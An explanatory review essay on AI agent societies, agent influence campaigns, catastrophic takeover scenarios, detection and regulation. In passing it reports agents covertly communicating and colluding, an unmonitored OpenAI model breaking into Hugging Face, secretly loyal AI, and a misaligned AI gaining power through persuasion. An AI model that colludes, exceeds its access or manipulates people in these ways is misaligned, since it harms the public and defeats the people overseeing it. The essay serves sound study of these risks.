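These statistics don't show that the agents influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested for that directly. If agents learned from approval, their later posts should have become more like their popular ones, and if they learned from conversation, more like the posts they commented on. Neither happened to any measurable degree, and no lasting leaders emerged.

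In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion, partly because they measured how much agents posted as well as what they posted. They found that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post than before it, and interpreted this as a response to reward. But posts were much more likely to attract comments in the site's first days than later. If early posts also had a better chance of upvotes, most of an agent's posts would come after its most upvoted post even if it ignored votes.

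Feng and colleagues have better evidence that agents can express norms. On 9 February, 96% of new posts came from a token-trading scheme. Agents in other communities wrote 886 posts about the scheme, and about a third were complaints. However, these complaints are not evidence that any other agent changed its behaviour.

Much of the agents' common behaviour came from shared instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and carried it out. Around 1 March, a new version included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%, though the data cover only four days after the change. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

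Posts promoting cryptocurrency in the main forum fell 83% after a rule against them, but mostly because the forum's overall traffic fell. Their share of the forum's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

It is also unclear how much people steered the agents. About 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, and a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts, since an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. It classified 15% of the agents with enough posts to analyze as autonomous and 55% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of the six viral episodes it examined clearly began with an autonomous agent.

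These percentages are less certain than they look. Li divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and counts any agent that scores above 1 as human-influenced. But Zerhoudi and colleagues report that on 5 February, during the 14 days Li studied, Moltbook changed the interval between agents' checks from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every check, for eight days on the old schedule and six on the new one, would score about 1.2 even without human influence. Even so, Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents do when left alone, because so few people run so many of the accounts.

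### Networks of models that agree

Agents influence one another more clearly in experiments where researchers tell them to take notice of their neighbours. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) connected 20 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and had them discuss a subject for 80 rounds. In the classic model of such a group, everyone repeatedly averages their neighbours' opinions, so the group ends up at a weighted average of its initial opinions.

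The agents reached near-agreement at about the predicted speed, but often on a different position from the one predicted. Predictions based on their starting opinions of whether they would end up for, neutral or against were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the agents leaned towards approval. The result depended on the subject and on biases that probably came from training. Similarly, in the naming experiments, a slight bias in a model decided which letter a whole group adopted.

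Agreement also depended on the agents' instructions. When Yazici and colleagues stopped telling agents exactly how much weight to give their own opinions, the remaining disagreement doubled. Moltbook's agents had no such instructions, which may explain why they didn't converge.

Models also differ in how much disagreement it takes to change their answers. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini changed its answer when only a minority did. Both models are old, so the exact figures matter less than the sharp change at the threshold. People's thresholds vary widely, but agents running on the same model may all have nearly the same one, so they could resist pressure for a long time and then switch almost together.

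### Similarity, tacit coordination and collusion

Agents can act alike without any contact, as in the 10,000 letters. Coordination can be tacit or explicit. In tacit coordination, agents adjust to what they see others do, without communicating about it. In collusion, they agree to pursue a shared aim, usually without the knowledge of the people they affect.

| Example | Kind | What would stop it |
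|---|---|---|
| Assistants make 10,000 letters slightly friendlier to loose dogs | Similarity | Changing the model |
| Moltbook's agents post less after an update to their checklist | Similarity | Changing the checklist |
| Dog owners' assistants see that others have covered the cost of fences, so they write about exercise | Tacit coordination | Hiding the other posts from them |
| The same assistants secretly agree which of them will answer each critic | Collusion | Closing the channel they use |

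Developers can close a communication channel only if they know about it. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research reported that many supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and acted together (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose each dog owner tells her assistant to register her for whichever of five council meetings the other owners will attend. The assistants can't communicate or see one another's choices, but they all use the same model and all choose the first meeting. This is tacit coordination because each assistant is trying to match the others, but there is no communication between them to block. The council could ask the same model which meeting it would choose if it didn't have to match the other owners. If it still chose the first,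 similarity alone could explain why the assistants all made the same choice.

Whether agents collude or are merely similar affects who is responsible. When agents collude, investigators can look for messages between them, and for an operator who ordered the collusion or failed to prevent it. When assistants merely share a bias, each user has approved her own letter, and the developer may not have known about the bias. Deleting the accounts would silence real people and leave the bias in place. Competition law has a similar problem, since it prohibits firms from agreeing on prices but generally not from charging the same price independently.

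Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European Union law gives too little protection against biased editing by AI writing assistants. The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on systems intended to influence elections or voting, but a writing assistant can favour one side without being intended to do so. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate, but the researchers think it is also inadequate.

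Developers are in the best position to reduce the bias, but may have little reason to do so. Röttger and colleagues found that telling a model to preserve the writer's position did not make its text significantly less extreme. Having a second model choose the version closest to the writer's position worked better, but people were less willing to use the result.

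## Could AI agents' influence become catastrophic?

Researchers who warn of catastrophe mean harm such as mass deaths or a society permanently losing the ability to govern itself. By contrast, if 70 agents persuade a town to let dogs run loose, somebody may get bitten, but the town can bring back the lead rule the next year. The researchers describe three ways a catastrophe could happen. A small group of people might use AI agents to take or keep power, an AI system might use agents for its own aims, or people might gradually lose influence without anybody planning it.

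### People who want power

A coup's success depends partly on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research which found that visible signs of control and expected support influence whether military units comply. Suppose plotters order a colonel to send tanks into the capital, while AI agents use fake accounts to pose as thousands of citizens and several fellow officers who support the new president. The colonel may obey, and his tanks would then make the support look real to the next colonel, so the agents would have to fool people only for an evening.

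The same paper notes that democracies now more often erode because elected leaders expand their own powers. These leaders already have an audience and a police force, so they could use agents mainly to harass critics and make the opposition look small.

AI could also reduce the number of people a plot needs. A traditional coup takes many conspirators, any of whom can refuse to take part or reveal the plot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a small group with highly advanced AI might manage without most of them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person. They think the greatest danger comes from leaders of AI projects, because an entire AI workforce could be built from a few compromised systems. If one of those systems were a popular assistant, its owner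 would control a large number of agents that people had chosen to use.

### An AI system with its own aims

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how such a system could use persuasion to gain power, for example by winning support for more data centres and less regulation of AI. It could influence public opinion through social media, but in a government or company with a strict hierarchy, it might need to persuade only the leaders. *AI Deception* (2023) distinguishes this soft power, which can also be exerted through AI companions and AI-led religions, from hard power such as threats and violence.

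There is some evidence that AI systems take serious actions nobody approved. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The incident makes the scenario harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that an AI system would seek political influence.

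### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions serve people partly because they need people's help. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and customs need people to pass them on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken this dependence by replacing human labour and thought in the economy, culture and government. People would still vote and shop, but their choices would have less and less effect on what happens.

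A custom that ruins the people who follow it tends to lose followers. If AI systems write, choose and summarise much of what people read, customs could spread without being good for anyone. People have had many generations to become wary of flatterers and salesmen, but little time to develop similar defences against culture made by AI. Kulveit and colleagues call these defences "cultural antibodies".

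In the town, residents might let their AI assistants write to the parks office. The office might use another AI to summarise the letters and a third to draft bylaws that raise its satisfaction scores. Each step saves somebody time. After ten years, the park might score very well but suit hardly anyone, even though nobody campaigned for that outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes this kind of loss of control as potentially an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, but notes that people disagree about how serious the problem is.

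### The argument in five steps

All three scenarios rely on roughly the same argument:

1. Agents can reach enough people.
2. They change what those people believe, or what they think others believe.
3. The change affects how people behave.
4. Institutions go along with it and do not correct it.
5. Nobody can undo it in time.

**Reach** is hardest to achieve for a group that doesn't already have an audience. Agents can post at almost no cost, but most AI-run campaigns found so far had few readers, and people can read only a limited amount each day. This is a good reason to doubt that a foreign operator with a thousand fake accounts could bring down a government, but a poor reason to doubt that the owner of a popular chatbot, or a government that controls the main platforms, could. Gradual disempowerment depends least on agents' ability to reach an audience, since people choose to use AI assistants.

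**Changing beliefs** matters most to a misaligned AI, which starts without an office, a party or an army. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares how persuasive such an AI might become to Go, where AI systems found strategies the best players had not imagined. Persuasion is harder to practise, because an AI system cannot easily check what would permanently change a voter's mind, whereas a Go program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won. In experiments, AI beat elite debaters mostly by writing more, and most of its effect had faded ten months later. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) also points out that getting people to change their votes is very difficult.

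Those experiments tested short conversations with strangers. Nobody has measured how much an AI adviser could change one minister's views over five years of daily contact, and in a strict hierarchy, influencing one minister may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The objection is therefore stronger against mass persuasion than against the persuasion of a few leaders.

Changing people's behaviour is a bigger obstacle for a group that plans a coup. Chatbots have persuaded people to sign petitions and give away a few pence, but a soldier who joins a failed coup may go to prison. People usually want to know who will stand with them before taking such a risk, and many will trust a friend's phone call over a thousand posts. But a ruler who has lost an election and refuses to leave only needs most citizens to stay at home. Agents could help him by making protest look hopeless, even if they changed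 nobody's opinion of him.

Gradual disempowerment would require institutions to fail repeatedly. The emails against California's clean-air rules suggest that officials can respond to apparent public opinion before anyone checks whether it is real. But officials also learn. New Mexico's environment department now asks people to confirm comments sent in their names, and Ohio's regulators gave little weight to suspicious comments.

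Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection to gradual scenarios in general. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that worsens the harm and leave out feedback that would slow it. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe with little opposition. He points out that past technologies produced conflict, and he expects people to interpret what AI is doing to them, form movements and resist. He makes a similar criticism of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption building up until society collapses.

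Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that competition can stop people from acting on what they see. A company that keeps its staff may lose to one that replaces them with AI, and countries face similar pressure. People can also misjudge the danger if the AI systems they consult share the same bias. Jedlička argues convincingly that a smooth decline is unlikely, but this doesn't make the future safe. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major upheaval, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank. Agents could spread such fear or direct public anger at the wrong people.

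**Permanence** turns a serious harm into a catastrophe of this kind. Past dictatorships have fallen and propaganda has lost its hold, which is evidence against permanence. Many regimes ended when soldiers or officials stopped obeying, so the scenario in which a ruler stays in power for good depends most on this premise. AI could help such a ruler by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. He would need AI that could police, administer and fight as well as agents that post on social media, so the danger from influence depends heavily on what else AI can do. In the slow scenario, Kulveit and colleagues argue, once institutions no longer need people's labour or consent, people have little left to bargain with when they finally object.

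The conclusion requires all five premises, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each had a 45% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 2%. But this calculation can understate the risk when the same circumstances make every premise more likely. Suppose one group has a 10% chance of gaining control of the main chatbots, platforms and security forces, and each premise has a 90% chance of being true if it does and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Each premise still has a 45% chance on average, but the chance of all five rises to about 7%, mostly from the case in which one group has control. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that limiting such concentrations of power could reduce the risk more than making each fake account slightly less persuasive.

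### Harms that need no takeover

Schroeder and colleagues list several ways in which swarms of AI agents could damage democracy without any single dramatic event. They call these "conditional claims" because the harm depends on whether platforms and advertisers reward coordinated posting. The table separates what investigators have observed from what is still projected.

| Harm | What is documented | What is projected |
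|---|---|---|
| Synthetic consensus | AI-run accounts posed as ordinary citizens in several countries | Large changes in what a public believes or thinks normal |
| Separate realities for separate groups | A network of fake news sites took opposite sides for different audiences | Groups that can no longer agree on basic facts |
| Contaminated chatbots | Some chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network | Operators reliably steer what models learn |
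| Harassment | Human trolls and simple bots have abused people online for years | Thousands of AI personas adapt to one target |
| Retreat from public debate | Some users have moved to private groups | AI agents empty the public forums |
| More attention for the famous | Platforms already display follower counts and verification badges | Ordinary people lose their audience because readers can't tell who is real |
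| Lost trust in elections and courts | Trust in many institutions was already falling | Agents deepen doubts until people accept "emergency" rule |

Harassment is the easiest of the projected harms to carry out, because the messages only have to reach their target. An operator who wanted to drive a park warden out of her job could have six agents each send her 50 messages a day. She would get 300 complaints a day, all worded differently and apparently from different residents, and might resign before anyone worked out that they came from one person. Schroeder and colleagues expect such attacks on journalists, academics, dissidents and whistleblowers. These are often the people who would expose a fraud or a seizure of power, so harassing them could also weaken the institutions that are supposed to correct such abuses.

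The attack on elections would take longer. Agents would raise small doubts about the electoral commission, the courts and the statistics office, perhaps over several years. A leader could then postpone an election or reject its result, and fake civic leaders could endorse the decision. Schroeder and colleagues present this as an extreme case. Politicians have cast doubt on elections without AI, which makes the danger plausible but makes it hard to know how much agents would add.

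### Why sceptics expect less

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who are among the best-known sceptics, doubt that a larger supply of misinformation matters much if demand for it stays the same. Suppose someone reads 50 posts a day, including two false stories of a kind they enjoy. If agents make such stories ten times as common, that person still reads 50 posts and may still want only two false stories.

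This is a strong argument about articles that people choose to read, but it is weaker when an agent replies to a resident's own post or an assistant quietly changes the wording of a letter. A crowd of agents can also influence readers without telling interesting lies. Each agent can simply write that it likes loose dogs, and readers will notice how many agree.

Rival campaigns can also cancel each other out. Lazar and Cuéllar describe elections as self-balancing, because a tool that gives one side an unfair advantage in one election will probably help the other side in the next. They add that early warnings about AI-generated content bringing down democracies have not come true, and that such content has been "more or less irrelevant so far".

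The figures they cite on democracy support their view, at least about the past. In 2016, 3.9 billion of the world's 7.5 billion people lived in democracies, or 52%. By 2024 it was 2.3 billion of 8.2 billion, or 28%. Much of the drop came when the researchers who compile the data reclassified India. Most of the decline happened before AI agents were in wide use, so they can hardly have caused it. But it shows that democracies can fail for other reasons, so even modest influence from agents might matter in one that is already close to failing.

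Opposing campaigns can cancel each other out only if both sides are free to respond. In an authoritarian state, the government can run its own agents and block everyone else's. Schroeder and colleagues also doubt that honest groups could keep up in open societies, because outrage tends to spread faster than careful argument and honest groups won't impersonate people. When many assistants share a bias, there may be no opposing campaign because nobody has noticed the bias.

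DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns affect public opinion. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case about campaigns up to late 2026. Their evidence applies less to an operator who already controls what people see, because most of the campaigns that investigators have studied came from operators without that control.

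### Is distrust a protection or a harm?

People who learn that many accounts are fake may stop believing what they read online. How well this protects them depends on whether they can tell which claims to doubt. Suppose a resident sees 1,000 claims about local politics in a year, of which 900 are true, and believes them all. If she becomes suspicious and believes only half of the true claims and half of the false ones, she rejects 50 false claims along with 450 true ones.

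| | True claims she believes | False claims she believes | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| After general distrust | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| After distrust of the right sources | 850 | 20 | 98% |

Someone who distrusts sources in general knows half as much, and her beliefs are no more accurate. She does better if she learns which sources to doubt, and she still believes nearly all the true claims.

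Distrust protects a society against operators who need people to act, but it helps operators who need people to do nothing. A colonel is less likely to join a coup if he suspects that the crowd cheering for it is fake, but citizens are also less likely to protest against the coup if they wrongly suspect that the crowd opposing it is fake. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may even want investigators to expose their fake accounts, because exposure makes people doubt everyone else's accounts too. An operator can also accuse real critics of being bots.

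Some reactions to distrust are healthier. People may rely more on professional journalists, or move to smaller groups where members know one another. A parents' chat may be kinder and more accurate than the town forum, but its members will hear less from people who disagree with them. Platforms also have a reason to act, since they lose money if users leave. Schroeder and colleagues expect them to reduce fake activity only enough to keep users engaged, because fake accounts also inflate the numbers platforms show advertisers.

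Distrust of unknown accounts seems mostly protective, but distrust of every source is itself harmful. Residents who ignore their town's forum but still believe the result of a ballot can correct a false impression of what the majority wants. If they think the ballot is fake too, they have no agreed way to find out what their neighbours want.

### How AI companies classify the risk

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own, and rated each on a scale from "low" to "critical".

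OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The revised framework (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that such harm might be impossible to stop or reverse once it had begun.

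OpenAI's approach makes sense for campaigns like those it has caught, which were small and ran on its own systems, so investigators could ban the accounts before they did much harm. The approach offers less protection against a model that is already persuading people when investigators notice it, and none against an operator who has downloaded an open model.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction and added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes conversations, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. DeepMind still calls the threshold "exploratory". It recommends the same level of protection against theft of the model as for its cyber and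 weapons thresholds, and argues against stronger protection because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

That reasoning is plausible for gradual changes in opinion, but less so for a coup that needs fake public support for only one night. The threshold also gives no numbers, so DeepMind has to decide what counts as substantial. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

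DeepMind's tests measure both how well manipulation works and how often a model attempts it. The experiments record people's attitudes, randomly assign them to an AI explicitly told to manipulate, an AI without that instruction, or no AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again (Google DeepMind, 2026). This is a sensible way to study how a person responds to a model, but it could miss a swarm of agents that each say something forgettable and together look like a majority. The threshold also covers only misuse by people, so it excludes gradual disempowerment. DeepMind assesses misaligned models separately, by whether they could evade oversight and undermine human control.

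OpenAI does list harmful manipulation as a risk in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its definition of manipulation includes influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI sets danger levels only for the other three risks on the list, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It prefers to monitor models for manipulation after release instead of testing them beforehand.

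In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because of a new model's hacking abilities and the Hugging Face break-in (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It does not appear to have published a replacement. DeepMind's April update added earlier warning levels for weapons and misalignment, but none for manipulation. Neither company therefore made much progress on this risk in 2026.

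Slow influence also doesn't easily fit these documents' descriptions of severe harm. The only figures in OpenAI's definition are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If agents spent ten years persuading a country to accept postponed elections, it would be hard to identify a single incident.

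## Detection, identity checks and disclosure rules

A covert campaign to let dogs run loose fails if its operator can't get accounts, if neighbours notice that the accounts work together, if few people see the posts, or if nobody believes them. Identity checks limit how many accounts the operator can get. Detection and disclosure rules expose accounts that only appear to be independent. Changes to ranking reduce the accounts' reach, and labels and replies affect what readers believe. Schroeder and colleagues aim to make swarms costlier to run and easier to discover, and don't expect any defence to stop every swarm.

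### How investigators recognise coordination

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, treat "a surprising lack of independence" between accounts as evidence of coordination. Their method has four steps:

1. Investigators choose a trace that independent people would rarely share, such as the same set of images.
2. They link each account to the traces it has left. Popular traces can count for less, since many people mention the same celebrity without any plan.
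3. They link accounts that share traces and drop the weakest links.
4. They inspect the groups of accounts that remain.

Suppose one forum member in 100 posts a particular photo of a dog. If members choose photos independently, the chance that two given members both post it is one in 10,000. The chance that both post the same five such photos is one in 10²⁰, so two accounts that do so almost certainly have something in common, but it may just be a dog club newsletter they both read. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks* also found people and bots working together, so coordination doesn't prove automation. Similar behavior doesn't prove a plan either, because viral trends and shared identities can also make people act alike (*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, 2026).

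A swarm that varies its posts leaves fewer improbable matches. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detectors on known fakes by adding campaigns written by a language model to real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels. The channels covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Detectors that looked for surface similarities missed many of the campaigns. One that compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, found all the loud campaigns but did poorly on quiet ones. In the hardest cases, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake.

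To catch 80% of the fake channels in one quiet campaign, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the real channels. Among the real channels, it flagged about 30% of those devoted to alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The rates probably differ because some channels relay the same news agencies or echo one another. A platform that removed every flagged channel could unintentionally silence one political side more than another.

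Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote for every channel. All the detectors failed there, because ordinary channels scored about 40 times higher for similarity than real ones do. Ordinary accounts on real platforms could also become more alike as more people let AI write their posts. Some simulated channels had only picked up a campaign's claims, but detectors mistook several of them for members of the campaign. Detectors may likewise mistake a resident whom the agents have persuaded for an agent.

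### Judging accounts one at a time

Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained detectors on AI imitations of real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. They then tested the detectors on the fox8 dataset, which includes the Twitter bots that posted a chatbot's refusals. The best detector scored only 0.72 on single posts. Averaging the scores of each account's posts raised the best result to 0.99, because it combined weak evidence from many posts. Twenty posts per account were enough to reach about 0.97.

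These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. The fox8 bots are a few years old and had revealed that they were bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues also found that text from a larger model was harder to recognise than text from a smaller one, and they say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

An account's history may be more useful than its text for detecting bots. In Katyal's (2026) *Account-history features for social bot detection*, a detector that used details such as account age and follower numbers scored 0.98 on 2,432 Twitter accounts. One that used only text scored 0.83, and its score fell when Katyal altered the bots' text to resemble people's. But 46% of the human accounts were verified, compared with about 1% of the bots, so many of the people were probably public figures with long histories. A person who had joined a forum only a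 week ago would be much harder to distinguish from an agent.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that bot-detection tests often overstate how well detectors work. It recommends comparing bots with very active real users and testing detectors on newer data and other platforms.

People do badly at this task too. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies typically found that fewer than half of the accounts people accused were really bots. La Gatta and colleagues analysed data from an earlier five-day experiment with bots that learned to avoid detection, and found that combining users' reports with AI predictions worked better than using either alone. Only 86 of the experiment's 225 recruits took an active part, but the finding makes sense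 if people and software make different mistakes.

### Why a good detector accuses so many people

If AI agents run 1% of a platform's 100 million accounts, a detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of real users will flag 950,000 agents and 990,000 people. Slightly more than half of the flagged accounts will belong to people, because people outnumber agents 99 to 1.

If p is the share of accounts that agents run, s the share of agents the detector catches and f the share of people it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged accounts that really are agents is

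ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

| Accounts run by agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | People's share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95,000 | 999,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 950,000 | 990,000 | 51% |
| 10% | 9,500,000 | 900,000 | 9% |

The same detector would work well on the town forum, where agents run 70 of 270 accounts. It would flag about 66 of those 70 accounts and two that belong to neighbours. A detector is therefore more useful where there is already reason to suspect a campaign than for scanning a whole platform.

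Staff could review flagged accounts before taking action, but at five minutes each, the 1.94 million accounts in the example would take about 160,000 hours, or a year's work for 80 people. A second automated check with the same error rates would reduce the number of real people wrongly flagged to about 9,900 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. In practice, someone who posts in an unusual way might fail both checks.

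How a platform responds to a flag matters as much as the error rate. A ban would silence 990,000 people in the example, while a request for further proof might take each of them a minute. X announced such a request in October 2026. When it suspects that a bot runs an account, it asks for a selfie video or a check through Apple's Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). This can show that somebody is present, but not that they have only one account or that a person will write the next post.

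### One person, one account

Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account on the site. It doesn't have to reveal the person's name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that could work on the forum as follows:

1. An issuer, perhaps a government office or a company, checks that a resident is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It then puts a credential on her phone.
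2. When she joins the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation which proves that she has a valid credential without revealing which one.
3. The phone also creates a pseudonym that is always the same for her on this forum. If she tries to open a second account, the forum recognises it.
4. Her phone creates a different pseudonym for any other site, so the two sites cannot use them to link her accounts.

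The operator would then need 70 people's credentials to run 70 accounts. If the forum accepted credentials from five issuers and each person could get one from every issuer, 14 people would be enough. The system limits how many accounts a person can have, but a resident could still let an AI agent write every post on her one account.

Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) have begun to put such systems on a firmer mathematical basis in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*. Their framework also lets people prove attributes such as their age, which could matter for laws that keep children off social media. Gioino (2026) argues in *Lawmakers say they're protecting kids* that these laws are quietly creating an ID requirement for the whole internet. If sites have to check age anyway, a proof that someone is over 16 reveals much less about them than a passport does.

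The best-known existing system is World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A white sphere called the Orb scans a person's face and iris, and an app on their phone stores the resulting code (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that about 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, but only about 1.1 million of them were in North America. If a typical American forum of 200 people began requiring World ID, it would probably keep at most one member.

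The company says it doesn't store biometric data, but Fortune (2025) reported bans in Spain and Hong Kong and investigations in Germany and Argentina. People who agree to a scan can receive a cryptocurrency token. That may attract people who need money, and they might also be the most willing to rent out their credentials.

Renting out credentials is hard to prevent, because the mathematics proves that a credential is valid, not that its owner is using it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation says issuers should limit the damage from transferred or stolen credentials, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest rechecking people from time to time. Suppose the rent is $20 a month. Seventy accounts would cost $1,400 a month, which might deter an individual but not a company. A million accounts would cost $20 million a month, and a million people would know about the arrangement. Identity checks therefore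 work best against very large swarms, while a small forum could remain an affordable target.

The checks also exclude people. Millions of internet users have no identity documents, and some can't travel to an issuer or don't trust it. In MIT's *3 Questions*, the researcher Nouran Soliman warns that a single issuer would have too much power. A government that controlled the only issuer could refuse credentials to its critics and create extra ones for its own AI agents, which would then be officially certified as real people.

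Even if the issuer is honest and the forum never learns a dissident's name, police who unlock her phone might be able to work out which accounts are hers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour verified but anonymous posting over rules that require real names. A site could reduce the harm further by letting people without credentials post and limiting only how much their votes count. This would make it harder for fake accounts to distort what the majority appears to think, without silencing people who lack credentials.

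### What the law requires

The European Union has broad rules on deception by AI, and the United States has a few narrow ones. This table shows the main rules and what they don't cover.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | Nobody may supply or use AI that manipulates or deceives people into decisions likely to cause significant harm | Influence whose harm is minor or hard to prove |
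| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Developers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, and mark AI-generated content | Duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks to public debate | Smaller sites |
| California's bot law | Bots may not deceive people about being bots in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election | Other subjects, and sites with fewer than 10 million monthly US visitors |

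Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The ban fits an AI companion that talks a lonely person out of their savings better than it fits a swarm of agents that shifts a town's idea of what is normal. In the town's case, a lawyer would have to show which decisions changed and that significant harm was likely. Minor harm, such as a few more dog bites, might not be enough.

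The transparency duties began to apply in August 2026, though an amendment that summer gave developers of existing systems a few more months to mark their output. The amendment also postponed until December 2027 the strict duties for systems intended to influence elections. Organisations that use AI to write text informing the public about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A company that approved every post could therefore be exempt, while the resident who runs the forum's agents as a hobby would probably have no duty to disclose.

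The Digital Services Act places its duties on platforms instead of on whoever runs a campaign, so it can still help when nobody knows who that is. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess risks such as coordinated fake accounts every year and give approved researchers access to data. These duties don't apply to a town forum, which is far too small.

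The dog campaign would also fall outside California's law as originally passed, because it involves no sale or election. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* finds no comprehensive federal law on these operations in the United States. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write binding rules on AI-generated campaign content, and clarified only that its existing ban on misrepresentation applies to AI. The commission's authority covers candidates and their agents, but not foreign governments or private companies that run AI personas from abroad. Prosecutors have used sanctions, money-laundering and foreign-agent laws against foreign operations, one case at a time.

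Stronger American rules would face a constitutional obstacle because the First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech. They would also face political opposition. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws, which The Regulatory Review takes to include the bot laws.

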